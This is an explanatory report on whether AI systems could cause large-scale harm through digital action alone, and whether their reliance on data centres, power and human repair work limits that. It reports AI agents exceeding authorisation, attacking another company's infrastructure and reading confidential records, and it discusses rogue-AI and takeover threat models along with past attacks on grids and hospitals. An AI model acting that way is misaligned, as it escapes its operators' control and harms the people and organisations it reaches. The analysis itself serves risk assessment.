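# Can AI cause large-scale damage through computers alone, and does its dependence on data centres and power prevent it?

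## What the question means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, and everything they do in the world starts with data sent from a computer. People who study AI safety disagree about how much harm AI systems could cause this way. Some point to how much of modern life runs on software. Others reply that AI systems depend on chips, electricity and repair work, nearly all of which people supply, so an AI that wrecked the power grid might also shut itself down.

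The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI programs had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei warned that a similar but more capable group could seize computers across the internet (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He said this could happen in six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Rai, *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*). Three days after the essay, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that experts doubted such a takeover was feasible.

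It is hard to weigh a warning like this without knowing where an AI model physically is and what counts as damage.

### Where an AI model runs

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections in a network. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does better on its examples. The result is a set of files stored in a data centre, a facility full of powerful networked computers, and anyone with access can copy them like any other files. Some developers publish their models' weights, and the report notes that nobody can recall them after release.

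An AI model's weights do nothing until a computer loads them and runs calculations on them. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the number of calculations at roughly 100 trillion for one reply. Companies run these on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), each of which performs trillions of calculations a second. They pack the chips tightly into fridge-sized racks, which give off so much heat that modern sites pump liquid coolant through metal plates to carry it away. The chips use less than half of an AI data centre's power, and cooling uses a significant share of the rest.

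According to *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), a data centre also contains storage, network switches and routers, and batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails. Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI's part of that has grown quickly. Ostrovsky estimates that by mid-2026 AI computing drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state.

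Much of this power comes from public grids. *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* (Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield) reports that companies now plan sites of up to 5 gigawatts, and that a new data centre in the US or Europe can wait more than five years for a grid connection. Some companies now burn natural gas on site instead, which makes them depend on a gas supply rather than the grid. Either way, *AI's Impact on Data Center Deployments and Operations* (Hjembo, 2026) notes that every query has to be processed at some physical location.

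An AI system can stop working in two ways. If the power fails, the model stops running, but its weights stay on the disk and can be run again if a person or a working machine restores the power. If every disk that holds the weights is destroyed, the system cannot be run again. Most of the argument about AI and infrastructure concerns the first case.

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools. It might create files, act on websites or hand work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' instructions and that they cannot stop by ordinary means. If an agent breaks a rule and its operators then switch it off, it is not rogue in this sense.

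The more common term in the technical literature is "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such scenarios can involve one AI system or many and come about by accident or on purpose. The term also covers people gradually handing over so many decisions to AI that they are no longer in control. A rogue AI in the sense used here is a case of active loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to control it.

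### From a signal to harm

Digital-only action is action that begins with a signal sent by computer, whatever machines or people do afterwards. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) describes two events in Germany from around the start of September. In one, researchers found some 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had turned an obscure German wiki into a message board. In the other, saboteurs physically attacked parts of the country's power system. The posts were digital-only action, but the sabotage was not, because it began with people at a site.

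A signal can lead to harm by four routes.

The simplest is that a digital service fails and its absence causes harm. On 12 November 2026, a fault in Microsoft's email service lasted about 24 hours. Staff in British hospitals and GP surgeries could not open their email or other systems for sharing patient information, according to Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure*. Microsoft found no evidence of malicious activity, but a deliberate attack that caused the same outage would have affected staff in the same way.

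A signal can also reach machinery that computers control, such as circuit breakers, water pumps and chemical valves. Engineers call this combination of computers and machinery a cyber-physical system. The damage is physical from the start, but the machine's design limits it, since someone who hijacks a pump can only change how it pumps.

Or the signal reaches a person, who reads a message and acts on it. The sender may have persuaded, deceived, threatened or paid them.

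The last route is through robots, meaning machines that can move around and handle objects across many different tasks. They belong in a separate category from pumps and breakers because a good enough robot could also repair a pump or replace a failed chip. Robots therefore affect both what an AI could destroy and what it would need people to do.

An AI that pays a courier to carry a parcel from one city to another is acting digitally under this definition, because its own contribution is an order and a payment, both of them signals. This may seem odd, since a person carries a physical object, but the case belongs to the route through people. A stricter definition could require the harm itself to stay inside computers, but that would exclude nearly every way in which anyone might die and so settle the question by definition. A weakness of the route through people is that the courier may refuse,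 ask what is in the box or call the police.

Damage that an AI causes by steering a vehicle also counts, because it starts with an electronic command to the steering. This is true whether the model runs in a distant data centre and sends commands over a network or runs on chips inside the car. The car belongs with the pumps and breakers because it can only drive. If the model runs on board, a crash destroys the hardware running that copy but doesn't affect any copies elsewhere.

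Taken literally, the definition covers almost everything an AI system can do, because a model's output is always data. The term is still useful because it draws attention to what the system is connected to. Bengio and colleagues name three features of the deployment setting that affect the risk: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system has to the outside world, and which actions its operators have authorised. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with free use of a cloud computing account may share the same weights but have very different opportunities to do damage.

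### Four levels of severity

"Large-scale damage" can mean anything from a week of disruption at banks to human extinction. The four levels below are a working scale made for this report, and other writers divide the range differently. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), for example, separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. These categories don't measure the death toll, and the paper notes that even when control cannot be regained, the result need not be extinction or catastrophe.

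1. Costly disruption: services stop and people lose money, perhaps a great deal of it, but few die.
2. Mass casualties: 1,000 deaths or more.
3. Collapse of a society's basic services, such as power, water and food supply, for months.
4. Human extinction.

An answer for one level does not carry over to the next, because each level requires something the level below does not. Even a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars, Amodei's figure, would count on this scale as a costly disruption unless people died in large numbers. To kill people, the damage must have a further effect, such as leaving a hospital unable to treat its patients or causing a plant to release something toxic. A single event in one place could kill a thousand people while the rest of the country kept functioning. A collapse lasting months would require many sites to fail together and stay down for longer than crews need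 to repair them.

The last step, to human extinction, is also different in kind. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, explains why in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team studied whether AI could kill everyone, and deliberately did not count a lesser global catastrophe or the collapse of society. Humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI trying to cause extinction would therefore have to keep acting after society began to collapse, and Vermeer lists the ability to continue without human support among the four things it would need.

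People also wrongly treat good evidence that no AI could exterminate humanity as evidence that none could kill a hundred thousand people. AI's dependence on human labour matters far more at some levels of damage than at others. Extinction would kill everyone who knows how to fix the data centres, whereas a day without email would leave the centres running.

### Three origins of an attack

The same blackout could start in three ways. First, a person might cause it deliberately, using AI as a tool. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals had used ARTEX, an open-source framework released for authorised security testing, to automate several stages of a break-in, according to Business Standard.

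An AI might instead pursue its own goals that conflict with what its developers or users want, which researchers call misalignment. The Hugging Face attack is the obvious candidate for an example. OpenAI said that its agents had exploited weaknesses in a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. In Rai's summary, Amodei saw a highly coordinated collective attacking targets unrelated to its assignment.

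The remaining origin is a malfunction or a misread instruction: the system does damage that nobody, the AI included, was aiming at.

An agent that pursues an assigned task by means its operators never wanted could fit either of the last two categories, and people can reasonably disagree about where the Hugging Face agents belong. One practical test is whether the system resists once its operators make clear that they want it to stop, since a system that has merely misread an instruction should have no reason to.

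Bengio and colleagues sort the cases differently, placing loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary software errors. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to the division used here. They classify scenarios in which almost everyone dies by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI. This report can treat their three human categories as one, since a general and a lone criminal have the same relation to the AI they use.

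The origin of an incident can be very hard to see from outside. After a run of outages in mid-November 2026 hit banks, airlines and the US National Security Agency, the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks wrote that the week's events were "not a coincidence". US officials said there was no evidence that cyberattacks had caused them. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes some of the trouble to a rapid series of security patches for flaws that AI tools had discovered. If that is right, AI contributed to the outages without anyone attacking. Real intrusions can also go unnoticed. India's computer emergency team described cases in which AI agents exceeded their authorisation and read confidential business records. The organisations affected found out only because the AI providers disclosed it.

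The AI's interest in surviving is directly relevant to only one of the three origins, an AI with goals of its own. A person who uses AI as a weapon is concerned with their own survival, and may not care if the model stops running once the job is done. A malfunction involves no weighing of consequences. But an AI with a goal generally has to be running to pursue it, which is all that "interest in surviving" means here. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, adds in an essay that the goals have to be long-term. An AI whose whole aim is achieved the moment the grid fails has no reason to keep the grid up.

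### The claim to be tested

AI systems depend on data centres, power and repair work that people provide, so a large attack on infrastructure or people would disable the AI that launched it. An AI that aims to keep running would therefore not launch one.

AI Impacts argues for this in the extreme case, where an AI kills everyone before it has shown that it can maintain its own supply chain. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra agrees that AI systems that killed everyone too early would destroy themselves too. She also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still depending on humans for key physical work, in which case the power would stay on and people would keep doing repairs.

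## Damage when digital services fail

When a digital service fails, the harm comes from interrupting whatever people were using it to do. The Microsoft outage of November 2026 led some British hospitals to cancel operations and disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). A sheriff's office in Colorado asked people to post bail in person, because its online payments relied on Outlook emails. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* describes staff elsewhere going back to phone lines, paper records and fax machines.

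The harm depends on how good these substitutes are and how long they have to last. A shopper whose card stops working can pay cash for a few days, but a company that cannot pay its suppliers for a month may put them out of business. Lloyd's recounts in *Counting the economic cost* that in January 2022, after a ransomware attack, the British company KP Snacks told retailers it could not safely process orders for at least two months. A shortage of crisps is only an inconvenience, but the same stoppage at an insulin supplier would be dangerous. Hospitals can tolerate the least delay, since a patient having a stroke cannot wait for the scanner to work again.

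### When many organisations fail together

In a correlated failure, many organisations fail at the same time because they share a supplier or product. This is worse than the same number of separate failures because it can take away the substitutes. If one bank's payment system fails, customers can use another bank, but not if the failure is at a company that rents computers to both banks.

Many organisations share suppliers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has about 30% of the cloud computing market and Microsoft's Azure about 20%, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. When a configuration error took down part of Azure for eight hours in October 2025, it affected Alaska Airlines, the NatWest bank and Heathrow Airport's website, and the Scottish Parliament had to pause its proceedings.

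AWS had suffered a longer outage the week before. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Programs look up the database's address in an online directory, which several copies of an automated program keep up to date. On the night of 19 October, one copy was running slowly and wrote an old entry over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old entry in a routine clean-up, which left the address blank. No program, including AWS's own, could then make a new connection through that address.

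Engineers restored the address in a little over two and a half hours, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's servers gradually lost its registration of them. It then tried to register them all again, but the attempts expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers held back new requests and selectively restarted parts of the system. Servers that were already running kept running throughout.

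The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents of this kind are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts, because nobody can foresee every way small failures will combine. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects more such accidents as companies add AI agents to systems that are already complex.

Organisations can also fail together when they run the same product on their own computers. CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their Windows machines. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update, and the machines that received it crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that this happened to 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand.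 By CrowdStrike's own count, about 97% were back online within a week. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

The Microsoft outage of 2026 was also slow to repair. At the worst point, more than 80% of North American servers of the affected type had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply a fix, restart it again and reconnect it. The main outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and affected companies including Anthropic and OpenAI.

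Estimates of its cost vary with what they include. International Business Times reports an Anderson Economic Group estimate of about $7 billion. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) gives $300 million to $500 million for insured losses alone.

These four failures were all accidents. So were most of the big cloud outages of 2026, which *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Accidents are good evidence of how many people depend on a service, but weaker evidence of how long an attacker could keep it down, because in an accident nobody is obstructing the repairs.

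### Deliberate attacks

The most costly attack covered here is NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back. Lloyd's, in *Illuminating cyber crime*, puts the worldwide damage at around $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost contact with half the servers in its network. Its chairman later said staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

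NotPetya was also a correlated failure, because it exploited a weakness in Windows, which its victims all used. WannaCry had exploited the same weakness a month earlier. It lasted only a few hours but reached more than 200,000 computers in over 100 countries, including some in Britain's National Health Service.

The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover hit a single company, which stopped production on 1 September and did not restart for five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the country at £1.9 billion and counted 5,000 affected businesses, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). Many were suppliers whose own computers worked but whose customer had stopped buying. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support them, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage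 estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*.

The £1.9 billion figure is a modelled estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* explains that the Centre adds up items such as lost business, the cost of rebuilding computer systems and suppliers' losses. Wells (2025) gives the estimate's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion.

JLR was down for far longer than any of the cloud services, probably in part because a company cannot trust its machines after a break-in until it knows what the intruders changed. More than three weeks into the stoppage, JLR was still investigating and extended the pause by another week (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). The Centre did not expect a full recovery until January 2026.

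### Deaths in hospitals

Deaths from a digital failure are harder to count than financial losses, because hospital patients die every day and no death certificate will give a computer outage as the cause. The best evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), a study of ransomware attacks on American hospitals. Ransomware locks an organisation out of its own systems until it pays.

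McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay could not assume they would find any deaths. American hospitals often give more treatment than patients need, so a hospital that does less for a week might do no harm. To test this, according to the working-paper version of their study, they compiled a list of 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021, which affected 163 hospitals, and linked it to the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over.

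The economists estimated the effect of an attack using a method known as difference-in-differences. They compared patients who were in hospital when the attack began with patients who had gone home, or died, before it. They then made the same comparison at hospitals that had not been attacked and subtracted the second difference from the first. The subtraction is needed because patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left, even without an attack.

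They did this with two comparison groups. One was similar hospitals in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's area, so they would not receive its diverted patients. The other was hospitals that were themselves attacked at least five weeks later.

The results of Neprash and colleagues can be put as deaths per 100 admissions:

- With the matched hospitals as the comparison, the average death rate was 3.74 per 100 and the attack added 1.27. Dividing 1.27 by 3.74 gives an increase of 34%.
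- With the hospitals attacked later, the average was 3.64 per 100 and the attack added 1.40, an increase of 38%.

For every 100 Medicare patients who were in a hospital when ransomware struck, an estimated one to two more died there than would have died otherwise. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 extra deaths for the matched comparison and 0.5 to 2.3 for the other.

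The percentages compare the extra deaths with the death rate of the average patient in the sample, but the patients who were in hospital during an attack were sicker than average. Relative to their own higher risk of dying, the increase would be smaller than a third. The number of extra deaths per 100 patients doesn't depend on this comparison.

Patient numbers at attacked hospitals also fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the working paper, McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already in those neighbouring hospitals.

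The main result warrants some caution. When Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest attacks, the estimates fell slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26, and the evidence for the lower one became weak. The data cover only Medicare patients, so they provide little evidence about children or younger adults. Much of the study period also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which put unusual strain on hospitals, although the comparison hospitals faced it too.

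In the working paper, however, McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase when they counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Perhaps some of the patients who died in hospital would otherwise have died soon after leaving, in which case the attacks shortened their lives by weeks rather than years. Or the longer window may include too many unrelated deaths for an effect of this size to be detectable.

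SecureWorld (2024), using the earlier version of the study, reports that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The true total is probably higher, since patients outside Medicare will have died too and the study's published estimates are larger. Even so, the average is less than one Medicare death per attack.

### A modelled attack on payments

The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major payment system and estimated a worldwide loss of $3.5 trillion over five years (Lloyd's, 2023). This is 350 times Lloyd's figure for NotPetya, but less than 1% of what the world produces in five years.

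In the scenario, attackers corrupt software that many financial firms share, and tens of thousands of networks receive it at the same time. Customers cannot pay, banks cannot clear payments, and lending between banks stops. The attackers scramble data and divert money, and finding and repairing all the damage takes months.

Lloyd's considered three levels of severity. In the mildest, payment platforms stop working and the world loses $2.2 trillion. In the middle one, malicious software spreads by itself and a massive amount of data also leaks. In the most extreme, which costs $16 trillion, the attack also damages transaction records and their backups, so people stop trusting the records of who has paid whom. The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of the three.

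The $3.5 trillion figure is the loss if the attack happens, not a forecast. Lloyd's gives the three levels probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%, or 3.94% in total. Multiplying 3.94% by $3.5 trillion gives an expected loss of about $140 billion.

The probabilities are also unreliable. Lloyd's presents them as the chance of each event within five years and gives the mildest event a 3.32% chance. But it also describes that event as a 1-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance of happening in any five-year period.

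This uncertainty is hard to avoid because nothing like the scenario has ever happened. Lloyd's lists no historical example for any of its three levels and acknowledges that there are few precedents. It also notes that most payment companies write their own software, may share few dependencies, and keep different payment systems separate, which makes a correlated failure much harder to cause. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that British government research also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

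The model is a limited guide to how severe such an attack could be, because it measures lost economic output and doesn't estimate how many people would die if they could not buy food or medicine. It also has the world economy recovering fully by the third year, so even the $16 trillion case describes a very expensive interruption rather than a permanent collapse.

### Disruption and destruction

Most of the damage in these cases was disruption, which ends when the systems come back, rather than destruction, which leaves a loss that remains after they do. Microsoft, for example, found no business messages permanently lost in its outage, because it extended the time its email service would keep trying to deliver them.

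People can recover from digital damage by reinstalling software and restoring data, but only while a copy survives. In the NotPetya attack, Maersk nearly lost its central directory of users and machines, which it needed to rebuild its network. A copy survived only because a power cut had disconnected the company's office in Ghana, as Andy Greenberg reported in Wired's *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (2018).

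Some victims never recover their data, even if they can replace their computers. In August 2023 the Danish hosting company CloudNordic told its customers that attackers had encrypted its servers and backups, and that most customers had lost all the data they kept there.

Conversely, physical destruction sometimes causes only a disruption. Haranas recounts that in March 2026 drones struck several AWS data centres in the Middle East, causing what AWS called structural damage, and customers moved their work to data centres elsewhere. Whether a loss of data is permanent depends on whether an intact copy exists out of the attacker's reach.

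Deaths are a clearer exception. Hospitals hit by ransomware were treating their usual number of patients again within three weeks, but some patients had died in the meantime. A failure that disrupts a hospital only temporarily can therefore do permanent harm to some of its patients.

The failures on record have reached the first level of this report's four-level scale, costly disruption. Some cost billions of dollars, and ransomware has probably killed dozens of people, but none came close to causing 1,000 deaths. Jackson reaches a similar judgement about damaging AI incidents. He and a colleague had modelled possible incidents on past cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters, and even the largest fell well below a national catastrophe.

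This is only partly reassuring, because past attackers were mostly not trying to kill anyone. Ransomware gangs want payment, so they need victims to believe that paying will restore their systems. An attacker who wanted people to die would have no reason to offer a way to recover.

At 1.27 to 1.40 extra deaths per 100 hospital patients, an attack would have to hit hospitals with roughly 71,000 to 79,000 patients in their beds to kill 1,000 of them and reach the second level. But that rate comes from attacks in which nearby hospitals were still working and could take the ambulances. If a correlated failure stopped all the hospitals in a region, patients would have nowhere else to go, and the death rate could be considerably higher.

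## Physical damage through computer-controlled machines

An attack on a computer that controls a machine can break the machine by sending it a wrong command, whereas an attack on a bank's or hospital's computers leaves the buildings and equipment intact. Service cannot return until someone repairs or replaces the broken machine. The power grid matters most because nearly every other service needs electricity. Attackers have caused physical effects in this way only a few times, so accidental blackouts are often a better guide to what a successful attack would do.

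### How computers and people run a plant

In a power station, steam spins a heavy rotor called a turbine, which drives a generator. If the turbine spins far too fast, it can break apart.

The computer that runs a steam turbine, called a controller, reads the turbine's speed from sensors and opens or closes a steam valve to keep the speed near a target. It repeats this many times a second. The controller cannot check whether a target is safe, so anyone who can change its instructions can change how the turbine runs.

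A safety system has its own sensors, and its only function is to shut the turbine down when its speed passes a limit. The power grid's equivalents are devices called protective relays, which detect electrical faults and disconnect the equipment involved. Many plants also have protection with no computer in it, such as a relief valve that opens under steam pressure and cannot receive commands.

Human operators watch the plant on screens in a control room. They can change the targets, stop the machine or send a colleague to close a valve by hand. They are much slower than the computers, but they can deal with situations that no programmer planned for.

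A fault usually causes damage only if the controller pushes the machine beyond its limits, the safety system fails to stop it, and the operators miss the problem or respond too late. If only the controller fails, the plant will probably shut down, and it can often restart within hours or days.

The layers of protection are less independent than they look, because operators see most of the plant through computers. In August 2003, alarm software at the Ohio power company FirstEnergy failed without the operators noticing. Over the next two hours, several power lines sagged into trees and shut off. According to the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report (2004), the operators did not act in time because no alarms appeared. The failure spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario.

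Attackers can also target safety systems. In 2017, hackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt.

### What attacks have done

In the 2007 Aurora test, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory showed that commands alone can wreck heavy machinery. They attacked a 27-ton diesel generator connected to a test grid, and within a few minutes it threw off pieces and stopped in a cloud of smoke. The test is good evidence that such damage is possible, but weak evidence of how hard it would be to cause at a working power station. The engineers had chosen the machine and designed the attack around it, and no operators were trying to stop them.

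Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, did similar damage outside a laboratory. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges separate out the type of uranium used in reactors and weapons. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speeds while the control room's screens showed normal readings, so the operators had no reason to step in.

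David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced about that number within months. Analysts still disagree about how much the attack achieved. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew over the same period. The attack did not interrupt any public service because Natanz does not provide one.

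The first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power cuts took place in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, when attackers struck three regional electricity companies within half an hour of each other and disconnected substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. Staff switched to manual operation and restored the supply within several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, describes the attacks in detail.

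The attackers used the companies' own control systems to switch the power off, and the heavy equipment survived. But they permanently disabled some communication devices at the substations, and two months later the companies were still running their networks under constraints. E-ISAC rated the effect on the power system as low because only a very small share of Ukraine's consumers lost power, and only briefly.

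On 17 December 2016, a second attack hit a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity. Staff restored it in a little over an hour, again by hand. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) analyses the malicious software the attackers reportedly used. In a 2019 analysis for the security company Dragos, Joe Slowik argued that the attackers had also tried to cause lasting physical damage by disabling protective relays, but that part of the attack failed.

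The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and low temperatures, involved many more sites, but nobody lost power or heat. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers damaged controllers at the farms, so the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but electricity generation continued. At the heating plant, the attackers tried to destroy data across the internal network, but security software blocked them.

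The same day, attackers also reached a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers stopped the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system at about 7:00 a.m. Staff began restoring the controllers from backups at about 7:30. They thought at first that a contractor had made a mistake, because maintenance was under way. Investigators took three months to reconstruct the attack.

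Accounts differ on how close Poland came to a blackout. A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to cutting power to almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska cites analyses in which the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. Both could be right if the minister was thinking of the large heating plant. The attacks disclosed in January were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, according to The Record.

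No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed equipment that a large population relied on for power. The Ukrainian attacks cut off the public's power without destroying the important machines, and the public did not depend on the machines that Stuxnet destroyed.

### What losing power does

Accidents have caused far larger blackouts than attackers have. The 2003 blackout that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people. Most had it back within a day or two, though parts of the United States waited up to four days. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that New York City had about 90 more deaths during the blackout than expected, an increase of 28%.

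One way to compare the 2003 blackout with Ukraine's in 2015 is by customer-hours, the number of customers who lost power multiplied by how long they went without it. A customer is an account, such as a household or a shop, so the 50 million people affected in 2003 would be 20 million customers, assuming 2.5 people per account.

- Ukraine, 2015: 225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours.
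- North America, 2003: 20 million customers × 24 hours = 480 million customer-hours.

By this measure the accident was about 350 times as large as the attack. The durations are rough averages, but no plausible values would make the two events similar in size. The ratio would fall to about 180 if the average outage in 2003 lasted only 12 hours, and rise to about 700 if the Ukrainian customers waited three hours instead of six.

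In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze power stations and gas wells just as people needed the most heating. The grid operator cut off customers to prevent a total collapse. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for as long as four days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds from exposure to cold. BuzzFeed News estimated that about 700 more people than usual died in Texas that week, with a range of 426 to 978. Neither figure separates deaths caused by the power cuts from those the storm would have caused anyway.

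The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal affected more than 50 million people (Catalan News, *Iberian blackout, one year on*, 2026). The power failed at 12:33. By 22:55, 55% of Spain's supply was back (*Blackout in Spain*). Full restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain (Katia Meyer-Tien, *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*).

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports seven confirmed deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. It also describes how blackouts kill people indirectly, for example through carbon monoxide poisoning when a family runs a fuel-burning heater in a closed room. Such deaths are easy to miss in a count of confirmed cases.

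*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Spain had 147 more deaths from all causes than expected over three days. The 95% confidence interval was −35 to 330, so the data are also compatible with no increase. The evidence is stronger for people aged 65 to 84, who had an estimated 94 extra deaths (95% confidence interval 63 to 125). The study's method cannot show that the blackout caused any of these deaths.

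The death tolls do not follow the number of people who lost power. Spain and Portugal lost power on a mild spring day and had it back by the next morning. Fewer people lost power in Texas, but many went without heating for days in freezing weather. An attacker can choose the season, and the attack on Poland came during a cold spell. The upper end of the BuzzFeed News estimate for Texas is close to 1,000 deaths, the threshold for mass casualties on the scale used here. A blackout of a week or more across a large, cold region could plausibly kill more than that.

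### A modelled attack on the American grid

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical attack of roughly this size. A hostile group hires hackers, who spend months getting malicious software into the control rooms of power stations in the northeastern United States. The software damages 50 generators on one day in July.

The attack damages only about 7% of the generators supplying the region, which Lloyd's says number nearly 700. The loss makes the grid unstable, and other generators disconnect to prevent damage. The blackout reaches 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC.

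Half the affected area has power again within three days. The rest takes longer, partly because the power companies do not know what damaged the generators and will not reconnect the undamaged ones until they find out. Meanwhile, heat kills people in nursing homes and hospital generators break down. A chemical plant without power contaminates the local water, and 10,000 people then need treatment.

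Lloyd's modelled three versions, which differ in the damage and in how long it takes to restore 90% of the supply. The losses are to the American economy over five years.

| Generators damaged | Time to restore 90% | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 weeks | $243 billion |
| 50 | 3 weeks | $544 billion |
| 100 | 4 weeks | $1,024 billion |

In the first two versions the damage is the same, but one more week of outage more than doubles the loss. The speed of recovery therefore matters about as much as what the attacker breaks.

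Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable but technologically possible. In its scenario, attackers get into more than 100 control rooms, but protective relays make the attack unworkable at 57% of them, and only about one infection in ten gives access to a vulnerable generator. The most extreme version raises the share of vulnerable generators from 10% to 20%. These shares are assumptions made in 2015, and nobody has measured the true ones by attacking a grid, so the dollar figures are better read as the cost of a certain kind of outage than as a prediction of what attackers can do.

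### Why some outages end quickly

Using controllers from different manufacturers helps protect a grid, because an attack that works on one type may not work on another, but default or shared passwords weaken this protection. The Polish wind and solar farms used controllers from more than one manufacturer, and the attackers damaged both main types because the owners had not changed the default passwords. They failed to damage some computers where the password was different. CERT Polska also notes that companies in the industry commonly use the same accounts and passwords at many sites. This means an attack can disable machines at several sites even if the machines have nothing else in common.

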